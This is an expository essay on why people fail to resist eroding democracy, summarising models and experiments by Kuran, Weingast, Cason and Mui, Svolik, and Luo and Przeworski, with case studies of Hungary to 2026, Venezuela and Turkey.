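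Their surprise fits Kuran's theory, but it also fits Lohmann's. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that East Germans put up with the regime until they saw the Soviet Union reforming and the border opening. Choosing between these explanations would take reliable evidence of what people privately thought in the summer of 1989.

### Protests that meet force

Kuran assumes that dissent becomes less dangerous as more people join. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), the blogger Tom Slee argues that this assumption is weak because a government can ignore a small protest in quiet times but not one large enough to threaten it. Beijing's Tiananmen Square, for example, did not become safer as more people gathered there in 1989.

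Belarus had a similar experience in 2020. In August, officials announced that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won another election with about 80 per cent of the vote. Enormous crowds marched through Minsk Sunday after Sunday, and workers at some state factories went on strike. Police beat demonstrators and arrested thousands within days, and tens of thousands by the end of the year. The protests shrank, and Lukashenko stayed in office.

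In 2015, Frye and colleagues included Lukashenko, along with Castro, among the harmless names on their list. After the crackdown, Russians might no longer have felt free to give an opinion of Lukashenko, so the researchers replaced him with Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former president of Kazakhstan. Nazarbayev may have become a sensitive name too after the authorities in Kazakhstan violently put down mass unrest in January 2022.

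By the middle of August 2020, Belarusians could see that many others opposed Lukashenko, but their security forces were not willing to stand aside, as those in Leipzig had on 9 October 1989. Kuran's model can describe this result, because in the model soldiers and police count for more than ordinary citizens and harsher punishment raises everyone's threshold for protesting. But it doesn't explain why the police obeyed in Minsk and withdrew in Leipzig, and what the police did seems to have decided the outcome in both cities.

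### How much people know about each other

In Kuran's model, everyone responds to the level of opposition in the whole society, but in reality most people see only a small part of it. In *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2020) simulated the theory on a computer, varying how much each citizen knew about everyone else. With some refinements, the simulation produced long periods of calm and a few sweeping revolts, which is the pattern history seems to show. The chance of a revolt depended heavily on how much people knew about the population.

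What the early followers could see mattered considerably more than what the first movers did. A brave person may speak out in any society, but little will come of it if the people most ready to follow know only what is happening on their own street. This fits the example in *Now out of Never* in which the result for ten people depended on the second person's threshold.

*An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution* (Makowsky and Rubin, 2011) simulates 1,600 citizens on a square grid. Each citizen wants to be honest but also to fit in with eight contacts and avoid punishment by two authorities. After 20 steps, a shock makes some citizens care more about honesty, as the revolt in Tunisia may have done for Egyptians in 2011.

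After the shock, more centralised regimes changed less than less centralised ones if citizens could find contacts only nearby, but more if citizens could search further. Centralised power had led people to hide more of what they thought, so more came out once they began to be honest. A smaller shock was also enough to tip the regime when citizens had longer-range contacts.

The way citizens choose their contacts explains part of this result. At the shortest range, each citizen has only eight neighbours and must accept them all. At the longest, she chooses from 80 the eight whose behaviour is closest to her own views. Wider networks therefore help dissidents find like-minded people, but this is different from learning what the whole country thinks. Wider networks might even mislead people about how many others agree with them.

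Slee argues more broadly that such simulations make it easy to study connections between individuals, so researchers neglect organisations, symbols and shared identity, which are hard to program. The Leipzig protests support his point about organisation. The peace prayers had brought people to the same church on the same day for years, so anyone who wanted to protest knew where and when to go without needing a leader to call a protest.

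### Explaining revolutions and predicting them

Slee also objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising, because before it secret opponents look exactly like contented citizens. He thinks this makes it too easy for researchers to attribute their own opinions to people who stay silent, and gives an example from Kuran's book. When a poll before Nicaragua's 1990 election turned out to be wrong, Kuran was quick to take it as evidence that the left-wing Sandinista government had oppressed people for a decade.

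List experiments partly answer this objection, because researchers use them to look for hidden opposition while the regime is still in power. But in Russia the method also found hidden opposition to Castro, whom Russians had little reason to fear criticizing, so a researcher looking for secret dissidents could easily mistake a flaw in the method for evidence of them.

A more radical version of the objection is that private opinion doesn't matter at all. Slee quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that "in politics obedience and support are the same". On a normal day, a ruler gets the same taxes from people who love him as from people who only pretend to. The difference matters when his power begins to weaken, because the pretenders have a reason to abandon him that his sincere supporters lack.

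In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran responds to the charge that his theory predicts little. He accepts that it can't predict when a revolution will happen, and argues that no theory could do so reliably while private preferences and thresholds stay hidden. He regards this unpredictability as a finding about revolutions, which repeated accurate forecasts could refute.

Kuran's theory implies that revolutions will take people by surprise. This is a fair defence of its failure to give dates, but it is an easy test to pass, and surprising revolutions also fit Lohmann's theory and Granovetter's threshold model. A harder test would use surveys to measure the gap between people's private and public opinions. If Kuran is right, sudden revolts should be more common where that gap is widest. Researchers would need to run list experiments in many autocracies, check each for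 undercounting, and then wait to see which governments fall.

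## Why voters keep an undemocratic leader in office

Voting against a rising autocrat is much safer than marching against him. If the ballot is secret, nobody can arrest Ana for how she votes, and she doesn't need to know how many others will vote the same way. A single vote almost never changes the result, so she might leave the election to other people. This free-riding can explain why people stay home, but not why millions turn out and vote for the leader.

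Most of these voters say they value democracy. According to Svolik, throughout the 2000s, while Chávez was weakening Venezuela's institutions, 70 to 90 per cent of Venezuelans agreed with pro-democratic statements, for example that democracy was the best system despite its problems. They were also deeply divided over economic policy, and a leader can use such a division to stay in office.

### Divide and rule

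*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens with different interests. A ruler faces two groups. He can respect the rights of both, abuse both, or abuse one and share the gains with the other. Abuse fails only if both groups resist, and a group that resists loses something by doing so.

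The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this into a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). A group loses 6 when the ruler abuses it. The ruler collects 3 of that, and the rest is wasted. If he abuses only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other. Suppose he abuses group A, and any group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works. Each cell shows how much A, B and the ruler gain or lose, in that order, compared with when he respects everyone's rights.

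| Ruler abuses A and pays B | B resists | B goes along |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1, 0 | −7, 1, 2 |
| A gives in | −6, 0, 2 | −6, 1, 2 |

Whatever A does, B does better by going along with the ruler. B gets 1 instead of −1 if A resists, and 1 instead of 0 if A gives in. A can predict this and knows that resisting would only raise its own loss from 6 to 7. So neither group resists, even though the country as a whole loses 3.

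If the ruler abused both groups, he could collect 6 instead of 2. But each group would then lose 6 by giving in and only 1 if both resisted, so they would be in the same coordination game as Ana and Ben, and he would fall if they came to trust each other. Sharing the gains with B leaves him with much less but makes him safe. B would go along with him even if it fully believed A's promise to resist.

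Weingast thought groups that deal with the ruler year after year might do better, since B could defend A now in return for A's help later. But Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can use repetition too, by making B the next victim if it resists. In their experiments, players in the ruler's role did target beneficiaries who had resisted, and even in repeated games they chose to divide the others at least half the time. When the researchers shuffled the other players' labels every round, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often.

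Communication also helped, though it shouldn't have if all the players were selfish. In the one-off games in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), rulers left both other players alone in 7 per cent of cases when those players couldn't communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when they could tell each other their intentions. Some beneficiaries apparently disliked the abuse enough to give up their share. But when rulers could read the messages, they used them to choose their victims.

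A secret ballot, rather like the shuffled labels, protects B's members from revenge, but it doesn't take away what they gain from the ruler. For a voter, that gain may simply be a government whose policies she likes, not stolen money.

### The price of punishing one's own side

Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, models an election in which an incumbent cheats and his challenger doesn't. Every voter dislikes the cheating, and all dislike it equally, so the results don't depend on some people caring less about democracy than others. Voters also care about policy, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between a candidate's position and their own. In a slightly simplified form, someone votes for the cheating incumbent if

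(*x* − *b*)² − (*x* − *a*)² > *d*

Here *x* is the voter's position, *a* is the incumbent's, *b* is the challenger's, and *d* is the value the voter places on fair elections. The left side is how much better the incumbent's policies suit her than the challenger's, which is what she gives up if she votes against him.

Suppose that positions run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, that Ana is at 7, and that *d* is 12.

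| Incumbent | Challenger | Price to Ana of punishing the incumbent | Value she places on fair elections | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 12 | Challenger |
| 8 | 2 | 25 − 1 = 24 | 12 | Incumbent |

Ana's opinions and her concern for fairness are the same in both elections. But because the candidates have moved apart, voting against the incumbent now requires her to sacrifice three times as much on policy. The incumbent loses all his natural supporters between 5 and 8 when the candidates are at 6 and 4, but only those between 5 and 6 when the candidates are at 8 and 2.

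Polarisation among voters also protects the incumbent. With the candidates still at 6 and 4, suppose 50 of 100 voters prefer his policies. If these 50 are spread evenly between 5 and 10, 30 of them desert him when he cheats, and he keeps 20. If 40 of them are at 10 and the other ten are spread evenly, six desert him and he keeps 44. If cheating also switches ten votes to him, he loses 70 to 30 in the evenly spread electorate but wins 54 to 46 in the polarised one.

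An incumbent who foresees this will cheat more in a polarised country. In the simplest version of Svolik's model, he cheats twice as much when half the voters are at the two extremes as when all voters are evenly spread, up to a maximum that the model sets. A large enough group of voters exactly midway between the candidates can deter him completely. They like both candidates' policies equally, so even slight cheating makes them all vote for the challenger.

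When Svolik lets the candidates choose their own policies, the challenger moves towards the incumbent's position to make policy matter less, so that voters will pay more attention to the incumbent's cheating. A polarised electorate can therefore give an incumbent some of the policies he wants even when he loses.

The political scientist Robert Dahl described a real case of this trade-off in his book *Polyarchy*. In March 1966, a Gallup survey asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad to ban the Peronists from future elections. The Peronist movement favoured workers and redistribution. The most educated people opposed the ban least. As Svolik points out, education usually goes with stronger support for democracy, but educated Argentines also tended to be better off and had more to lose from a Peronist government. Three months after the survey, a military coup suspended Argentine democracy.

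### Choosing a president in Venezuela

Svolik tested his theory in a survey of a representative sample of Venezuelans in late 2016. Respondents chose between two invented presidential candidates, each with an age, children, a favourite sport, an economic policy and a plan for the electoral system. The personal details made the candidates more realistic and gave respondents other reasons they could cite for choices they might not want to explain.

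In the contests he analysed, the left-wing candidate would expand the country's social programmes, the Bolivarian missions, and the right-wing candidate would close them. Each candidate would either appoint impartial new members to the Supreme Court and the Electoral Commission or leave both bodies heavily biased towards the government.

| Who would appoint impartial members | Vote for the left-wing candidate | Vote for the right-wing candidate |
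|---|---|---|
| Both candidates | 58% | 42% |
| Only the right-wing candidate | 41% | 59% |
| Only the left-wing candidate | 71% | 29% |

The left-wing candidate lost 17 points when he refused to reform these bodies, enough to turn a win into a defeat. The right-wing candidate, who was already behind, lost 13 points for the same refusal. But most of the voters who switched were moderates. Svolik reports that most left-wing voters stayed with their candidate even when only his opponent offered an impartial commission.

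On a political scale from Chávez to the opposition leader Henrique Capriles, a candidate who refused to reform the biased electoral commission lost the voters across a range about half the distance between the two men. Svolik estimates that this could reduce the candidate's vote by as little as 20 per cent, because so few Venezuelans were in the middle. A candidate who could gain more than that from the commission's bias would have no electoral reason to reform it.

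These figures come from a draft marked preliminary, and the main estimates use only 459 responses. Svolik also warns that the small changes on the far left are hard to interpret, because almost everyone there already backed the left-wing candidate. The undemocratic choice in this experiment was to leave a biased system alone, and voters may punish a candidate more for proposing to rig a fair one.

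### What Americans will overlook

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each person made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and two policies. In some contests, one candidate also supported an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or prosecuting journalists. The survey described these positions neutrally, without calling them undemocratic. Other candidates had unremarkable entries in the same place, such as service on a committee that set the legislature's timetable.

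A computer combined these details at random, so the undemocratic candidates were otherwise no better or worse than the rest on average. They won 38.3 per cent of the vote instead of 50, a loss of 11.7 points. The size of the loss varied with the kind of contest.

| Contest | Points lost by the undemocratic candidate |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 |
| Both candidates from the same party | 13.3 |
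| Candidates from different parties | 10.4 |
| Voter sees little difference in policy | 12.9 |
| Voter sees a very large difference in policy | 3.0 |
| Realistic contest between a Democrat and a Republican | 3.5 |

The true loss among voters who saw a very large difference in policy could be anywhere from zero to about 11 points.

To find the realistic contests, Graham and Svolik kept only those in which a Republican faced a Democrat and was further to the right on both economic and social issues. The random combinations had included many candidates whom voters rarely see, such as Republicans with left-wing policies, and these had made it easier to cross party lines.

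Graham and Svolik describe the result as 3.5 per cent of voters punishing undemocratic behaviour, but this slightly understates the public's willingness to do so. Roughly half the voters in an average contest already preferred the other candidate and so had no vote to withdraw. The undemocratic candidate lost about 7 per cent of their own supporters. Even so, a 3.5-point loss can change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have won by less than about 7 points. Only 5.1 per cent of seats in the House of Representatives had margins that small in 2016, and 15.2 per cent did in 2018.

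Respondents were also more lenient toward their own party. In contests between the parties where neither candidate was undemocratic, 63.1 per cent chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 per cent still did, so about one supporter in eight defected. When the other party's candidate did so, he lost about a third of the respondents who would otherwise have crossed over to support him. After accounting for policy, Graham and Svolik estimate that people punished their own party's violations about half as severely as the other party's.

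They also estimate how much each feature of the candidates mattered to voters. Democracy had a weight of 18 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for party, 27 per cent for economic policy and 33 per cent for social policy. Any one of the other three could outweigh democracy, and in real elections a voter's party and policy preferences usually favour the same candidate.

Voters punished some violations more than others. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, while those who suggested that the governor ban protests lost only 10.2. Being convicted of underpaying taxes or reported to have had extramarital affairs hurt candidates more than the undemocratic positions did. The low penalties therefore can't be due to a general reluctance to punish candidates. They probably aren't due to ignorance either, because in an earlier round of the survey the vast majority of respondents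 correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic.

### An assault on the eve of an election

The May 2017 special election for Montana's only House seat provided another, real-world test. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate Greg Gianforte assaulted Ben Jacobs, a *Guardian* reporter who had been questioning him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements of Gianforte the next morning. But most Montanans vote by post, and the authorities had already received more than 90 per cent of the postal ballots. People who voted in person knew about the assault, while almost all postal voters had decided without knowing.

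Graham and Svolik compared how the Republican vote had changed since November 2016 among in-person and postal voters, using 87 precincts in the five counties that counted postal ballots separately. They estimate that the assault reduced Gianforte's vote share by 3.6 points among people who voted in person. The losses were largest in politically mixed precincts and tended to disappear in strongly Republican ones.

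Gianforte won by 50.2 per cent to 44.1. About 73 per cent of ballots were postal, so if those voters had known and deserted him at the same rate, he would still have had between 50 and 51 per cent of the votes cast for the two main parties. That estimate assumes the five counties were typical of the state.

The comparison uses real votes, so it avoids the problem that people may behave differently in surveys. It is less clear that the voters were judging an attack on democracy. Some may have seen a threat to the free press, and others a man who lost his temper. The precinct totals also do not show which individuals changed their minds.

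### What invented candidates can't show

The American experiment could overstate how much voters punish undemocratic candidates. Participants read about each violation in one plain line. A real politician would deny it, justify it or accuse his opponents of something worse, and friendly newspapers would repeat what he said. It is also easier to say one would vote for the other party than to do it.

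Other features of the study could make the punishment look too small. Graham and Svolik deliberately used mild violations to imitate the gradual erosion of democracy, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would react to a leader who cancelled an election. The main figures also count only which candidate people preferred. Some people who would never vote for the other party might still stay home, which would reduce their own candidate's margin by half as much as switching sides. Graham and Svolik did find more abstention among people with a strong preference for an undemocratic candidate.

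These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. The exact figure of 3.5 per cent is therefore less certain than the finding that voters punish a candidate less when they have more to lose from his defeat. That finding appears in both countries, and the Montana result is consistent with it.

### Other reasons to tolerate cheating

The voters in Svolik's account know that their candidate is breaking the rules and vote for him anyway, but some real voters may not think he is breaking them. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen reported a similar experiment with invented candidates in Poland. People who held more firmly to liberal democratic principles, such as limits on what an elected majority may do, were more likely to punish candidates who violated them, even candidates from their own party.

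In the inequality, *d* would then vary from voter to voter. Someone who believes that judges should not overrule an elected government may place no value on their independence. She thinks the government is carrying out the people's will, so she isn't trading democracy for policy. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign beliefs about democracy, although they could randomly assign the candidates' positions. Some Poles may have adopted a view of democracy that excused what their party was already doing.

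Voters may also believe that the other side will cheat if it gets the chance. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley et al., 2023) found that American partisans were more willing to undermine democracy the more they believed their opponents would. In experiments, participants who were told that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

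This kind of mistrust would weaken voters' check on the incumbent even if they cared a great deal about democracy. In the earlier example, Ana valued fair elections at 12 and deserted the incumbent even though it meant giving up 8. Suppose she now thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the challenger would cheat just as badly. Voting for the challenger then gives her only a 30 per cent chance of fair elections, which is worth 3.6 to her. That is less than the 8 she would give up, so she stays with the incumbent.

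An incumbent therefore has a reason to accuse his opponents of planning to rig elections, whether or not they are. The results of Braley and colleagues also suggest a remedy that Svolik's account doesn't offer, which is to correct voters' mistaken beliefs about their opponents. This can be easier than resolving real disagreements about policy. But it would work only where the opponents were more trustworthy than voters believed, and the effect of a correction made in a survey may not last through months of campaigning.

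The political scientist Larry Bartels holds politicians mostly responsible. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he argued that European public opinion had been much more stable than talk of a populist wave suggested. On his account, the Hungarians and Poles who first elected the governments that later weakened democracy wanted fairly conventional conservative parties, not authoritarian rule. The leaders of those parties then used their power to entrench themselves.

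Bartels's argument is strongest for a leader's first victory, when voters may have little idea what he will do. It is harder to apply to later elections, when voters have seen what he does. Svolik's theory is about those later elections, and it also attributes the damage to democracy to the leader. Bartels and Svolik differ mainly over how much of that damage the public could be expected to prevent.

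### Whether there is a majority to act

All 100 voters in the earlier example dislike cheating and would reject it if they could vote on it alone. But an election makes them choose between whole candidates, and in the polarised electorate 44 of them still vote for the incumbent. That leaves a majority of 12 against the incumbent, who can overcome it by switching seven votes.

Unlike the hidden opposition in Kuran's theory, the 44 aren't afraid of anyone, and learning exactly what the others thought would give them no reason to change their votes. If they ever marched, it might well be in support of the incumbent. Svolik adds that people who won't even say in a survey that they would vote against an undemocratic candidate are very unlikely to join protests or civil disobedience against one.

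In some of these elections, a majority may still oppose the undemocratic candidate. In the Venezuelan experiment, the right-wing candidate won 59 per cent when only he offered impartial institutions. If a real government miscounted such a vote to stay in power, the majority that voted against it would then face the problem of coordinating resistance. But in a safe American district where the undemocratic candidate starts with 60 per cent and loses 3.5 points, most voters have knowingly preferred him, so there is no opposing majority to organise.

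One way to build a majority against undemocratic candidates is to make it easier for voters to punish them. A party's primary does this because its supporters can reject one candidate without helping the other party. Graham and Svolik found that undemocratic candidates lost more votes in contests within a party than in contests between parties, but only by about three points. In most states, the voters who would punish these candidates most severely can't vote in the primary because they belong to the other party.

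A leader's supporters may also have more to lose by voting him out once he has been in office for a while. Svolik argues that Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan politicized social divisions that were only simmering when voters first elected them. A country could then have a majority willing to defend fair elections when such a leader takes office but lose that majority by the time he begins to rig them.

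## Why gradual and legal steps do not set off resistance

An elected leader can often weaken fair elections without provoking voters, even while most of them would still defend those elections. He does it in small steps, each lawful and open to an innocent explanation.

### What the steps look like

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) compares six ways of dismantling a democracy. Open-ended military coups, self-coups and blatant fraud on election day had become rarer since the Cold War, while the other three had persisted or grown. In executive aggrandizement, the elected leader takes each step through a vote or a legal decree, so he can claim a democratic mandate. In strategic election manipulation, he packs the electoral commission, changes the electoral rules or keeps opponents off the air long before polling day, and rarely breaks the law obviously. In the third, coup plotters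 claim to be rescuing democracy and promise elections. They did so in 85 per cent of successful coups since 1990, compared with 35 per cent before.

Few people will march over voter registration rules. Judges and journalists may see the danger sooner, but Bermeo points out that a leader can dismiss them as special interests and portray civic groups as tools of their foreign donors. Established democracies also routinely change their electoral and media laws, so it is hard to prove that any one change has a bad purpose. Some of the institutions under attack do shelter corrupt people, so anyone who defends those institutions loses credibility.

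### Six small steps

Suppose the opposition's lead in a fair election is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 points. The incumbent takes six steps, each worth 2 points to him. The opposition wins only if its lead is bigger than his total advantage, so each step lowers its chance of winning by about 17 percentage points, and after the sixth he can no longer lose an election.

Ana values being able to vote the incumbent out at 60, so each step takes 10 from her. Stopping the first step would cost her 15 in lost wages and risk, and that cost rises by 5 with each later step because the incumbent uses what he has gained to make resistance harder. Everyone in the example is like Ana and they all act together, so nobody free-rides or doubts the others.

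| Step | Chance of voting him out afterwards | Cost of stopping this step | Loss if this and all later steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loyal broadcasting regulator | 83% | 15 | 60 |
| 2. Loyal judges | 67% | 20 | 50 |
| 3. Redrawn districts | 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 4. Tax raids on critical newspapers | 33% | 30 | 30 |
| 5. Loyal electoral commission | 17% | 35 | 20 |
| 6. Ban on the main challenger | 0% | 40 | 10 |

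If Ana judges each step by itself, she never resists, because she would always lose more by stopping it than the 10 she loses by allowing it. By avoiding a loss of 15, she ends up losing 60 in total.

If Ana looks ahead, she sees that the same reasoning will lead her to accept every later step, so she should stop the first. Stopping the second or third would still be worthwhile. At the fourth, she would lose 30 by resisting and save 30, and after that she would lose more than she saved. The ban on the main challenger would probably alarm people most, but by then she has very little left to defend.

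Looking ahead helps only if stopping one step ends the whole series, perhaps because the incumbent loses office. If he can bring the same plan back every year, Ana loses 15 each time she resists, and after four years she has lost as much as all six steps would have taken from her. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, describe a similar model in which the other branches of government can refuse a leader more power, but he keeps what they have already let him take, so his next request starts from a higher level.

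### Voters who see it coming

Even voters who look ahead and know exactly what the leader is doing may not save democracy. In Luo and Przeworski's model (*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, 2023), voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. Some challengers share the voters' views exactly, and the rest are extremists.

Suppose the voters are at 0, the incumbent is at 0.3 and extremist challengers are at −1. If dissatisfaction is the square of the distance, as in Svolik's model, the voters' dissatisfaction is 0.09 under the incumbent and 1 under an extremist. If only one challenger in ten shares their views, the power to replace the incumbent reduces their expected dissatisfaction by about 0.009 per election (a tenth of 0.09). Electing an extremist to punish him would immediately raise their dissatisfaction by 0.91, so they knowingly let him entrench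 himself.

If the incumbent is instead at 0.8 and half of all challengers share the voters' views, the power to replace him is worth 0.32 per election, so voters want to keep it. But he can see that they will probably vote him out however he behaves, so his only hope of staying in office is to tilt the elections.

Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safest when voters find the competing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Even then, voters may have to let a popular incumbent gain some security in office.

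### Autocrat or reformer

Voters also have to guess what a leader wants. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) shows how this uncertainty can let democracy erode even when citizens fundamentally oppose authoritarian rule. In the paper's model, the leader may be a closet autocrat, who wants power for its own sake, or an ideologue, who wants only to change policy. Both begin with the same kind of reform.

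Suppose the six reforms would not harm Ana if the incumbent were an ideologue. It then makes sense for her to stop the first step only if she is at least 25 per cent sure that he is an autocrat (15 ÷ 60). She needs to be 40 per cent sure at the second step, 63 per cent at the third and certain at the fourth. If her suspicion grows from 20 per cent at the first step to 35, 60 and then 90, she learns from every step but never acts. If she had started at 30 per cent, she would have stopped him at the first step.

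Voters in the model of Chiopris and colleagues tolerate reforms up to some limit, which is higher when voters badly want a policy change or think autocrats are rare. As Grillo and colleagues explain, an autocrat and an honest leader may then both propose the biggest reform that voters will accept, so the proposal doesn't help voters tell them apart. A stricter limit could expose an autocrat, but it would also stop an honest leader from carrying out policies that voters want.

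Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports their model. The Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and began replacing senior judges. Polish courts had earlier struck down laws to vet judges for collaboration with the communist secret police, and the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, said he was completing that vetting. Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, argues that his actions could have been those of either a sincere anti-communist or an autocrat. Using Polish surveys, she found that people could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of the party, particularly if they believed Kaczyński's explanation.

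Such beliefs may be partly an excuse. Nalepa also found deep polarisation in Poland, so the partisan trade-off that Svolik describes probably played a part too. But in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, Chiopris and Nalepa (2024) found in an experiment around the 2019 elections that citizens with less experience of democratic rule were more likely to re-elect leaders making sweeping changes when unsure of those leaders' intentions.

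Opposition politicians could warn everyone else, but they have something to gain from a false alarm. In a model by Miller that Grillo and colleagues discuss, the opposition is tempted to raise false alarms when the public mobilises too readily. The incumbent then has less reason to show restraint, because his opponents may try to overthrow him anyway.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, had plausible democratic credentials. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland and Hungary* notes that it began in the opposition to communism, and it had left office peacefully after losing the 2002 election. In April 2010, Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote. Electoral rules written by earlier parliaments turned this into 68 per cent of the seats, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution.

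That summer, Fidesz changed the nomination rules for the Constitutional Court so that it no longer needed other parties' agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on large public-sector severance payments, parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. Defending those payments was not a popular cause. Parliament later enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and Fidesz chose the new ones.

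At the end of 2010, new media laws in Hungary created a regulator with five members, all chosen by Fidesz for nine-year terms. In April 2011, Fidesz and its ally passed a new constitution without a referendum. The old one formally dated from 1949, so replacing it did not sound sinister. The two parties also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200. In November 2012, the European Union's highest court ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination, but by then others held many of the posts.

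A new electoral law in December 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, which sounded like a way to save money. It also redrew the districts and rewarded big victories by adding a winning candidate's surplus votes to the party's national total. And it abolished the second round of voting. Opposition parties had been able to compete in the first round and then unite behind whoever did best, but now they had to unite before the election.

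| Election | Fidesz and ally: votes | Fidesz and ally: seats | Main opposition lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53% | 68% | Socialists 19%, Jobbik 17%, LMP 7% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | Left alliance 26%, Jobbik 20%, LMP 5% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | Jobbik 19%, Socialists 12%, LMP 7%, Democratic Coalition 5% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | Joint list of six parties 34% |
| 2026 | 39% | 26% | Tisza 53% |

In both 2014 and 2018, Fidesz and its ally won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. More than half of voters had chosen other parties, but these ranged from the green LMP to Jobbik, then a far-right party, and many of their voters disliked one another as much as they disliked Orbán. In 2022 the opposition finally united and did worse. Some former Jobbik voters evidently refused to follow their party into an alliance with the left. Russia had also invaded Ukraine a few weeks earlier, and Orbán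 promised to keep Hungary out of the war. He won 54 per cent of the vote, enough to beat any combination of opponents.

Tens of thousands of Hungarians demonstrated against the new constitution in January 2012, without success. But when huge crowds protested against a planned tax on internet use in October 2014, the government dropped it within days. Anyone with an internet connection could see that the tax would cost them money, while it was much harder to see how a change to the Constitutional Court would affect them.

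Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, broke with Orbán in 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up child sexual abuse. That July he took over Tisza, which DW's *Magyar's Tisza secures two-thirds majority in parliament* (2026) describes as relatively unknown until then. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026. Fidesz and its ally won 38.61 per cent and 52 seats. Orbán conceded that night.

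Tisza's victory had several causes. Magyar's past made it harder to dismiss him as a defender of the old order that Fidesz had replaced. Opposition voters also concentrated on one party, and the parties that failed to enter parliament won less than 3 per cent of the vote between them. Central European Times' *Hungary's political earthquake* (2026) describes the economy as stagnant, and PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts turnout at a record 79.5 per cent, based on preliminary figures. The result alone is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

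Orbán's steps had made him harder to remove, but voters could still do it, and he lost the election by almost 15 points. His own electoral law helped Tisza turn 53 per cent of the vote into 71 per cent of the seats, enough to rewrite his constitution. His concession doesn't show whether he was an autocrat or an ideologue, because overturning such a clear defeat would have required an open seizure of power.

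In *Alarm or Caution?*, published four days before the Hungarian election, Somer and McCoy (2026) counted 25 countries where democracy had eroded since 1990. Only four had returned to their original level of democracy.

### Venezuela and Turkey

Venezuela's opposition first reacted too little and then too much. When Chávez called an election in 1999 for an assembly to write a new constitution, opposition parties ran separate campaigns, as if it were an ordinary contest, and lost badly. Chávez then alarmed business leaders, trade unions and the Church by making laws by decree. In 2002 and 2003 his opponents tried mass protests, a general strike and a military coup, and all failed. Somer and McCoy describe how the opposition then split over whether to contest elections. In 2005 it boycotted the vote for the legislature, which allowed Chávez's party to control both the legislature and the Supreme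 Court.

In December 2015 the opposition won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, and Bermeo took this as a sign that erosion could be reversed. But Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, still controlled the courts. In March 2017 the Supreme Court announced it was taking over the legislature's powers. It partly backed down within days, but the ruling set off about four months of mass protests, in which more than 100 people died. The army stayed loyal to Maduro. In July 2024 officials declared him re-elected without publishing detailed results, while the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had won easily. Police crushed the protests that followed. Maduro stayed in power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

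In Turkey, Erdoğan put 26 constitutional amendments to a single referendum in 2010. Most of them extended civil and social rights, but a few helped the government fill the courts with loyalists. Somer and McCoy recount that many democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Some people who saw a threat also voted for it, because they thought its defeat would make Erdoğan more authoritarian.

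Turkey's mass protests of 2013 began over a plan to build on Gezi Park in Istanbul, and spread after police attacked the protesters. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over judges, and according to Bermeo more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months, but this did not set off protests on the scale of Gezi. The next protests that large came in March 2025, when police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, days before his party was due to name him its presidential candidate. He remained in jail, and his trial for corruption opened in March 2026.

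In both countries, the largest crowds formed around an event that everyone noticed on the same day. By then the government controlled the courts and police, much as the incumbent does in the later steps of Ana's example.

### Whether a clear line would help

If people agreed in advance on a line that no leader may cross, they wouldn't have to work out his intentions, and each could expect the others to react when he crossed it. Weingast argued that a constitution can provide such a line. The best example in these three countries is Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, which İmamoğlu won by about 13,000 votes. The authorities annulled the result, and he won the rerun by about 800,000. South Koreans also responded within hours when their president declared martial law in 2024.

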